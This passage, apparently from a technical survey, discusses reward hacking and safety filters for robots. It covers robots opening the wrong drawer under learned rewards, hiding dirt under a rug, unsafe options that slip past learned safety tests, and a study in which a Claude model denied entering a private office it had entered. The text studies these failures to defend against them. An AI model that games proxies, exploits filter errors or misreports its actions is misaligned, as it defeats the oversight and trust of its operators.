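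Confinement thus removes every hack that needs an unsafe state. It also limits the harm from the other hacks, since for any policy π that stays inside the set

J_true(π) ≥ the minimum of J_true over all safe policies

How much confinement limits the damage from reward hacking depends on which states the safe set includes. If the region is safe enough for bounded exploration, a hack inside it can't do much damage either. But confinement doesn't ensure that the robot does its task, such as cleaning a table.

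A chance constraint allows the robot to leave the safe region in up to a fraction δ of runs, so hacks that need an unsafe state remain possible in those runs. If leaving lowers a run's true reward by at most L points, it lowers the average by at most δL.

A smaller safe set can increase the advantage of hacking over honest work. Suppose the designers shorten the permitted stretch of rail to protect a vase, so that wiping now reaches only five spots. If the mat is wide enough to cover all ten spots from the shorter stretch, using it scores five points more than wiping on the proxy, up from two.

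### Which proxies are hackable behind a filter

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable when a robot has finitely many states and actions, can reach every state, and may use any policy. The result still holds if the robot is limited to a smaller set of policies, as long as that set contains an open set, i.e. a region where the designer can change every action probability slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

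A hard constraint violates this condition. A safe policy must give every unsafe action a probability of exactly zero, and any increase makes it unsafe. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the safe policies as a subset of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without an open set, in which the same imperfect proxy is unhackable on one set and hackable on the other.

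The theorem does apply if the filter counts as part of the robot's environment. The states are then those that the robot can reach inside the largest controlled-invariant set, and the robot may request any action, because the filter replaces the unsafe ones. The policy is therefore unrestricted, and the policies that give every request a nonzero probability form an open set. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) make a similar simplification for robots whose motion is not random, treating the task of earning reward without ever failing as an unconstrained problem inside a controlled-invariant set.

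Behind a perfect filter, a proxy is therefore hackable unless it ranks all safe policies in the same order as the true reward, or one of the two rewards ranks them all equally. For a chance constraint, the theorem applies without this restatement, because the permitted policies already contain an open set. If a policy's probability of leaving the safe region is strictly below δ, it stays below δ under small enough changes to the policy's action probabilities.

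With confinement, the proxy has to be right only inside the safe set. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 point of true reward, but the proxy gives nothing for the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy is therefore higher for the worse policy, which makes it hackable. If the safe set excludes the kitchen, the two rewards agree on everything the robot can still do, so the proxy is no longer hackable, but the robot can't clean the kitchen.

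Designers could also limit the robot to a finite list of tested policies. If the robot with three rooms can't choose at random, it has only eight policies, and the proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable even with the kitchen in the safe set. A proxy that rewards only the attic is still hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. Neither result means that the designers' proxy is unhackable.

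*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a similar theorem about errors in the model of the robot's motion. Two models are "exploitable" if, under the same reward, one policy is better than another in the first model but worse in the second. Exploitability is almost unavoidable on large sets of policies. A robot that trains in a simulator can therefore choose the worse of two policies even if its reward is correct and both policies are safe.

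These theorems concern what is possible. How often training actually reaches the bad policies is a question for experiments.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues measured hacking during ordinary robot training. Their robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it is already partly open. The researchers count a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further.

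The arm runs a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. The network first learned from demonstrations, then trained on a reward in simulation, for 40 rounds of 126 runs each. One reward came from Robometer, which scored eight camera images from each run. Another came from a model that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained in *RoboReward* to grade robot videos from 1 to 5. For comparison, Luo and colleagues ran the same training with the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

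Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five training runs.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |
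| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The first three rewards taught the robot to open drawers, including the wrong one. On the physical arm, the share of trials in which it opened the wrong drawer rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent, and the rise was consistent across training runs. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for policies trained on the simulator's measurement.

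Engineers usually check a reward model by testing whether it scores successes above failures. Lee and colleagues found support for this check in simulation, where more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Robometer passes the check, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85 per cent of the time. But it scores a success above a wrong-object failure only 54 per cent of the time. The overall figure hides this problem because most failed runs achieve very little and score low.

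Luo and colleagues then scored the same videos with a different instruction, to open the top drawer. Runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and runs that had opened the top drawer without completing the original task averaged 0.60. Robometer apparently detects that a drawer has opened but not whether it is the one named in the instruction.

### Which errors grow

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a formula. If training maximises the average score but also penalises distance from the initial policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best new policy produces each run with probability

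p_new(run) ∝ p_old(run) × exp(r(run)/β)

where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all the runs it can replace.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other run. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Wrong-object failures should therefore become more common along with successes, despite scoring slightly lower, at the expense of runs that achieve little. If every run earned the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to about 30 per cent of runs and wrong-object failures from 14 to about 23 per cent.

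Stronger optimisation can reduce success. In a simpler version of the experiment, training consisted only of choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. In two runs with one of the training algorithms, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 in the first run and from 14 to 53 in the second, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

The second task was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the decoy and stacking the correct cube. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with cubes from one of the two positions. Before training, Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that decoy stacking would become more common only in the arrangement where a near-red decoy always occupied the higher-scoring position.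 Decoy stacking rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement. In the other two, it fell from 18 per cent to zero, and success rose to at least 84 per cent.

The rule predicted the result correctly in all nine comparisons, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. Applying the rule takes 120 to 512 runs of the initial policy, while training once takes 5,040 runs. But someone first has to decide which errors to look for and identify them in the initial policy's runs.

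### Would a boundary have helped?

Luo and colleagues did not test a safe set. A common workspace boundary is a box that the gripper may not leave. A box around the whole cabinet would have made no difference, because it would contain both drawers.

A tighter box might work for one instruction by keeping the gripper away from the upper handle, but the next instruction may be to open the upper drawer. The designers would need a new box for every task, and each box would have to encode the drawer the instruction refers to, which is what the reward model got wrong.

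The state could instead include the position of the upper drawer, and the designers could declare unsafe every state in which that drawer is more than 20 millimetres further out than at the start. This would exclude wrong-object failures by definition. However, the designers would need to have thought of this mistake, and they would need a sensor on the drawer or a reliable camera estimate of its position.

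The safe set's tolerance also matters. The initial policy succeeded in 88 of 512 simulated runs, and in 85 of those it moved another drawer by more than one millimetre. A safe set with a one-millimetre tolerance would therefore exclude almost all of these successes. Luo and colleagues put a similar rule in the reward, which gave no points if any object not named in the instruction moved by more than a millimetre. After training with this reward, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 runs.

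### Re-rendering the scene

Their more successful remedy changes the images that Robometer scores:

1. After each simulated run, restore the simulator to the moment of each of the eight images.
2. Put every object that the instruction does not name back where it was at the start. Leave the robot and the named objects as they are.
3. Render the images again and give them to Robometer.

If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back in its starting position, and the robot gets no credit for opening it. In trials on the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer 10.8 per cent of the time, less than half the rate with ordinary Robometer training, and the success rates were about the same. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69 per cent, three training runs with the new reward ended with no decoy stacks, and success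 rose from 19 to 82 per cent. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

Like a limit on side effects measured from the starting state, the method treats changes to unnamed objects separately from the task, but it ignores those changes instead of penalising them. For the table-wiping carriage, it would put the mat back and reveal the dirt. It would also show a broken vase as whole, so the robot would not be penalised for breaking it. One advantage is that, unlike penalties based on the starting state, the method gives the robot no reason to prevent changes that people make.

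Re-rendering leaves the robot where it was, so it would not have stopped the simulated claw that placed itself between the camera and the object. The method also can't directly score runs on a physical arm, because it needs a simulator that can reset each object.

### A robot that hides dirt

In the cleaning task, the designer knew the hacks and designed the constraint with them in mind. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a world of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can move, vacuum up dirt, empty it into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. It can carry dirt from only one patch at a time.

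The proxy reward counts the cells that look clean, apart from the bin, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin. A robot can raise the proxy without raising the true reward by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. In 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. A policy that delivered dirt to the bin scored 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward.

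Osei defines the cost of a run as the number of patches the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Then in every run

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost

The proof goes through what can happen to each patch of dirt. A patch that the robot covers, or is still carrying at the end, adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. A patch that it delivers adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. An untouched patch adds nothing to any of the three.

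If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K, the identity gives

true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − K

in every run. With K = 0 the two are equal, so over whole runs the proxy ranks policies correctly.

A limit of zero defines a safe set in which no dirt lies under a rug and the robot's hands are empty at the last step. Osei suggests enforcing such limits by blocking actions or ending the run early. Blocking the robot from putting dirt under the rug is not enough, because it could still finish with dirt in hand. If the bin is d moves away from a patch, the robot needs d + 2 steps to pick up the dirt, carry it over and drop it in. The filter must block the pickup if fewer steps remain, and after a pickup it must make the robot head for the bin in time. This is another case of controlled invariance, with dirt and time in place of position and speed.

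Osei tested a penalty of 2 points for each unit of cost, not the hard limit, and compared the result with training on the proxy alone. Both final policies reached a proxy score of 23, but the one trained without the penalty covered two patches and delivered none, while the one trained with it covered none and delivered two.

According to Osei, the second policy also never abandoned dirt. But its run had a reported cost of 1 and it covered nothing, so it must have ended the run holding dirt. The figures for the other policy are also inconsistent, because Osei lists a gain of 2 for a rise from 20 to 23.

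Discounting may explain the leftover dirt, since it weakens a delayed penalty but not a hard limit. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, so when the robot picks up dirt, a 2-point penalty 14 steps later counts for slightly less than the 1 point it gains immediately. Taking the dirt and never delivering it therefore scores higher than leaving it on the floor, though delivering it would score higher still.

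The two policies also differed in their training data, since half of each batch for the penalised policy came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the policy without the penalty. The demonstrations therefore account for part of the improvement. Osei trained and tested the policies on a single layout and compared only one final run of each.

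Because of this identity, a designer who can measure the proxy and the cost exactly can subtract one from the other to get the true reward. The program records every rug in this small world, but in a real room, detecting hidden dirt may be as hard as detecting clean floor, and a robot could hide dirt in ways that the cost does not include. The experiment is evidence that a constraint can stop a hack that the designer already knows about.

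### Using up the permitted risk

A designer can also try to keep a robot inside a set by making failure expensive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how expensive it must be when the motion is predictable. Suppose a failed robot stays failed and loses C points at every later step, while other steps earn between r_min and r_max. If an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, it earns at most

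[r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action therefore always scores higher if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any penalty C above 0.11 is enough to guarantee safety. If a hack can yield a reward of 5 per step, the threshold rises to 0.53. A designer who has not thought of the hack may therefore set the penalty too low.

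Massiani and colleagues proved that, without random motion, a large enough finite penalty always produces the best safe policy. As with a filter, "best" means best according to the reward the robot receives, so reward hacks inside the safe set remain possible.

When motion is random and the designer permits some risk, the reward for failure can determine how much of that risk the robot takes. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) gives an example in which a robot on a grid loses 1 point for each step on its way to a goal. Some cells can end the run in failure, and the designer permits failure in up to 90 per cent of runs. The table shows the average total reward for three routes, with the failure probabilities that these totals imply.

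| Route | Failure probability | Failure earns 0 | Failure earns −10 | Failure earns −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 87.5% | −3.0 | −11.75 | −90.5 |
| Green | 10% | −3.8 | −4.8 | −13.8 |
| Blue | 0% | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |

All three routes satisfy the limit. Van Havermaet and colleagues want the robot to take the green one. If failure earns nothing, the robot takes the red route, because failing early spares it the penalty for the remaining steps. The chance constraint allows this reward hack. If failure earns −100, the robot takes the long blue route and uses none of its permitted risk. The green route scores highest only when failure earns between about −42 and −1. To choose a number in that range, the designer must already know the routes and their risks.

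The same thing happened in simulated navigation tasks. With a failure reward of 0, a standard method for learning under an expected-cost limit learned to maximise its risk of failure. On another map, it mostly avoided the dangerous areas when the failure reward was −500, and at −5,000 it avoided them completely and took longer routes.

Van Havermaet and colleagues propose leaving the failure reward out of the objective. Their method ignores failed steps when it estimates how good an action is, and does not count the rewards missing after a failure as zeros. The robot then aims for the best result in runs that don't fail, and only the constraint limits its risk. Setting the failure reward to zero would not remove it from the objective, as the red route shows. Schmid and colleagues similarly propose counting only the cost of safe runs. On the map where the standard method had maximised its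 risk, the new method found shorter routes with much less risk. On the other map, it performed equally well with failure rewards of −500 and −5,000. It failed more often there than the standard method, but stayed within the limit.

The method removes only the incentive created by the failure reward. If the carriage earns points for dragging a mat over dirt in runs that end safely, the method leaves that incentive in place.

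## Whether the safe set can be drawn correctly in advance

Keeping a robot inside its safe set is useful only if the states in the set are safe. The designers may include dangerous states or leave out states the robot needs to reach for its task. Even if the set is correct, the robot may misjudge which state it is in.

Suppose a loose bracket makes the last five centimetres at each end of the rail dangerous, but the designers declare the whole rail safe. With disturbances of up to 0.1 metres, the safety filter lets the carriage aim anywhere within 0.9 metres of the middle. A disturbance can then push it into a dangerous section, even though the proof that it never leaves the declared set is still correct.

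Designers can guard against such mistakes by declaring less of the rail safe, but then the carriage can't reach the dirt near the ends. If the set is too narrow, no policy can keep the carriage inside it.

An error in the position sensor has a simple remedy if the designers know how large it can be. Write x̂ for the measured position, W for the largest disturbance and E for the largest sensor error. The carriage stays on the rail if the filter requires

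|x̂ + u| ≤ 1 − W − E

With E at 0.05, the carriage's target position must be within 0.85 metres of the middle instead of 0.9. This margin doesn't help when a program classifies the vase as upright or not from a photograph, because the classification is either right or wrong and a margin in metres can't correct an error.

### Limits written by hand

The simplest way to specify a safe set is to limit the robot's joint angles, speeds and forces, and the region its gripper may enter. The robot's sensors measure most of these quantities, and an engineer can check a limit by driving the robot up to it.

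Hand-written limits fail when the designers leave something out. The posture limits for URSA's four-legged robot, for example, did not cover the edge of the training area. A limit can also be too tight. The one-millimetre tolerance in the drawer task would have excluded almost all of the initial policy's successes.

### Sets learned from demonstrations

A program can also learn the safe set from recorded runs. Successful runs alone are not enough, because they don't show why the robot never went to some places. If a demonstrator wiped the table only between −0.6 and 0.6, the position 0.8 may be dangerous, or there may have been no dirt there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) therefore uses both runs that reach the goal and runs in which a constraint is deliberately broken to show where the set ends.

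The tests used simulated robots that steer around a block or through a narrow passage, using small camera images. Each robot started with a safe set learned from recordings and updated it while practising. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the simplest robot never learned to get around the block. Its early policy often missed the goal, and these failures shrank the estimated safe set until the program classed almost every movement as unsafe and the robot stayed where it started.

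Quessy and colleagues' remedy is to discard the latest 25 episodes from the training data when the robot has done too badly in them. The robot could then learn from as few as 25 demonstrations. They argue that this also improves the program's estimate of where violations occur, but the discarded episodes could include collisions, the examples that show where the boundary is.

### Sets learned from images

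Some failures are easy to recognise in a photograph but hard to define in numbers. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. It has three learned parts:

- An encoder turns camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and a world model predicts how z changes with each action.
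- A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images that people labelled, is negative when sweets have already spilled.
- A value function V(z) is negative when a spill has become unavoidable.

The value function approximately satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. This is the calculation behind a reachability-based filter, applied to predictions of what the cameras will record. Because it averages over the possible next states instead of taking the worst one, it gives no hard guarantee when the motion is random.

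The training data consisted of 1,300 runs. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag safely in 150 and spilled sweets on the table in 150. Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The reported rates correspond to spills in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Most of the remaining spills were small. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled a single Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

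They also measured the errors of such a filter on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where they could calculate the correct set. The image-based filter wrongly classed 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. When they trained the world model on data without right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to avoid the obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that missing data can also cause the opposite error, because a world model can make false predictions about situations missing from its training data and the filter may then overlook failures there.

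Engineers can use conformal calibration to limit how many dangerous actions a learned filter misses. The filter gives each action a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) scored 598 actions known to be hazardous and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. If a new hazardous action comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the filter has at most an 11/599 chance, or 1.8 per cent, of missing it.

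This limits the risk for each hazardous action, not for a whole run. If the filter accepts 2 per cent of hazardous actions and its errors are independent, a policy that proposes 100 hazardous actions has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The calibration also gives little information about how many safe actions the filter refuses.

That number depends partly on the encoder. If the encoder drops the position of the vase, for example, a movement that would hit the vase looks the same as one that would miss it. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If cell j contains a_j safe actions and b_j hazardous ones, the overlap is

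(the sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (the sum of a_j over all cells)

To block every hazardous action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block every cell that contains one, including all the safe actions in those cells. A trained classifier can distinguish actions within a cell, but no classifier can separate two situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

In one test, a simulated ball rolled through a maze with a randomly placed block that appeared only in the camera images. The test compared safety filters that used three different encoders: an ordinary world-model encoder, one trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. It also included 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of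 hazardous actions overall.

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% |

With the ordinary encoder, the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. In 484 pairs it refused the push in both scenes, although the push was safe in one. In the other 116 it accepted the push in both, although the push was dangerous in one. The overall figure of 2 per cent did not show the much higher rate for hazards that the block caused.

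A planner using the separate encoder's filter reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, as many as with no filter. It hit a wall or the block in about 7 per cent of episodes, compared with 48 per cent without a filter. With the other two filters, it reached 39 and 32 per cent of the goals. The classifier also matters, because the same kind of classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions even when Mootz and colleagues gave it the block's exact position. They tested only one maze and one world model.

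### Dangers that depend on the objects

A robot carrying a cup of water over a laptop could ruin the laptop by spilling the water, even if it collides with nothing. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that enforces common-sense rules about such cases along with limits on collisions. The risk also depends on how the objects are arranged. In an example from *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026), the same movement is less risky when there is a shelf between the cup and the laptop.

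Other filters receive the rule at run time. *VLSA* (2025) aims to derive a barrier function from the instruction and the camera image. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the user names objects the robot must avoid while wiping up dirt. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of the condition to avoid. Designers don't have to fix every rule in advance with these filters, but a person or a model still has to recognise the danger.

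*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models respect such constraints when they control a robot. Each of the 11 tasks combines a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the robot must clear a knife off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. If the model declined, a simulated operator urged it to continue up to three times.

Six models took the hazardous action in 14 per cent of episodes when they answered questions about an imagined robot, and in 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase, with no measurable change in the three closed models (two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic).

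Failure to notice the hazard explains only some of these results. Across all settings, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes. In the settings where they controlled the robot step by step, they did so in 55 per cent and never mentioned the hazard in 32 per cent. A separate filter that acted on the models' warnings might therefore have blocked many unsafe actions, but Alt did not test one.

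*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), found more evidence of misperception. Five Claude models almost always behaved well in written versions of six everyday scenarios. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these figures do not estimate how often such failures would happen in real homes.

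The two studies are compatible, because Alt made sure the information revealing the hazard was always in the model's input. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations even though it knew or suspected that it had. Although this is a failure of honesty rather than perception, it means designers should measure whether a robot has left its permitted area instead of asking the model.

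### Safety hacking

A learned safety test will accept some unsafe options, and a program that searches for high rewards may find them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls it safety hacking when a selection procedure returns an option that passes the learned test but violates the true safety requirement. Unlike reward hacking inside a correct safe set, safety hacking involves options that the set should have excluded.

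They study a procedure that draws N options independently, discards those that fail the test and returns the one with the highest learned reward. For any reward level t, let A be the probability that a single option is safe, passes the test and scores above t. Let B be the same probability for an unsafe option. The chance of safety hacking is then at least

(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

This is the probability that an unsafe option scores above t and no safe one does. If no safe option can score that high, A is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − B)^N. Suppose 1 per cent of the carriage's possible movements pass the test, break the vase and clean faster than any safe movement. The chance of choosing one of them is then at least 1 per cent with one sample, 63 per cent with 100 samples and 99 per cent with 500.

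The paper's main theorem covers cases where safe options can also score high. If unsafe options that pass the test are sufficiently more common among the very highest scores, the chance of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows. This can happen even if the test accepts very few unsafe options and its average error is tiny.

Wachi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulation in which 39 per cent of options were safe and passed the test, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the rest failed. The unsafe options were worth less but had much noisier reward estimates. The unsafe share of selected options rose from 2.3 per cent at N = 1 to 99.96 per cent at N = 8,192.

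The effect was much smaller with language models. The researchers drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts, filtered them with one safety model and judged the selected answers with another. With one reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1 per cent at N = 1 to 13.4 per cent at N = 256. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8 per cent. More search therefore increases the danger only if the reward model gives higher scores to unsafe answers that the filter misses.

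Staying close to a reference policy limits the effect. If a fraction κ of the options that pass the test are unsafe under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from that policy restricted to passing options, then

|new unsafe share − κ| ≤ √(χ² κ(1 − κ))

If κ is 1 per cent and χ² is 0.25, the new share is at most about 6 per cent, however large N is. The penalty doesn't remove the unsafe options that the test already accepts.

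The theory applies directly to a robot that draws complete motion plans independently from a fixed policy, discards any that a learned test rejects, and carries out the best remaining plan unchanged. It does not cover a filter that checks one command at a time, a search that builds a plan step by step, or reinforcement learning, where each round of training changes which actions the robot tries next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive searches could amplify a filter's errors more, but they haven't shown this, and none of their experiments used a robot.

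The same concern applies to conformal calibration. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work. A policy trained for reward behind a learned filter may propose exactly those actions whose danger the filter underestimates.

### A filter with a reward of its own

Engineers sometimes train the safety filter by reinforcement learning, which creates a second reward that training can exploit. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Yin, Lu and colleagues penalise the filter for violations and for changing the policy's commands, and give it a bonus when it leaves a command almost unchanged.

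If a filter's reward consists only of penalties, it may score best by ending the run early. Suppose the filter loses 10 points for a violation, which also ends the run, and half a point per step for the corrections that keep the carriage on the rail. Over 100 steps, a filter that keeps the carriage on the rail loses 50 points, while one that lets it run off at once loses only 10.

Yin and colleagues guard against this by giving the filter a survival bonus at every step and an extra penalty if a severe violation ends the run early. With a bonus of 1 point a step, the careful filter in the example gains 50 points in total and the careless one loses 9.

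The filter still learns to weigh safety against the reward for leaving commands unchanged. Suppose it earns 1 point for leaving a command unchanged, loses half a point for correcting it and loses 10 for a violation that doesn't end the run. If we ignore later steps, the filter scores higher on average by letting a command through whenever the chance of a violation is below 15 per cent. The violation penalty is also the same whether the carriage goes one centimetre or half a metre too far.

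Yin and colleagues therefore check the trained filter separately. They search all states in the safe set and all possible requests for the case where the filter's output takes the robot furthest past a limit. If the robot stays inside the set even in that case, the filter keeps it there at every later step, whatever reward the filter was trained on. The filter can learn without a model of the robot, but this check needs one. The check covers linear motion without disturbances and linear limits, such as the two ends of the rail, and it assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly.

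### Simple limits or a complete reward

Defenders of safe sets can reply that simple physical limits, such as the ends of the rail, are much easier to specify and check than a complete reward. Nakamura and colleagues found it hard to get the reward right in a simulation where a robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. They tuned the reward's weights and included a penalty for toppling, but the robot still toppled a block in 36 per cent of runs. Adding their learned filter reduced this to 20 per cent.

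The reply is strongest for quantities that the robot measures directly. If a filter checks the carriage's position, the sensor error is known, and the limits are correct, no unsafe position passes the test, so the robot cannot exploit one through safety hacking. The bounded gripper force in Xiao and colleagues' laboratory is useful for the same reason.

The safe set is harder to draw correctly in advance for dangers outside the robot. In the maze, a filter that used only the ball's position and speed had to reject 56 per cent of safe actions to limit the hazards it accepted to about 2 per cent, because it had no information about the block. A filter that recognises the block or a spill needs a learned model, which can make the same kinds of errors as a learned reward.

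Designers can combine physical limits with a learned filter, as long as some action always satisfies the physical limits. Those limits must take priority when the filter rejects every action or outputs its own correction. A mistake in the filter could then still break the vase but not send the carriage off the rail.
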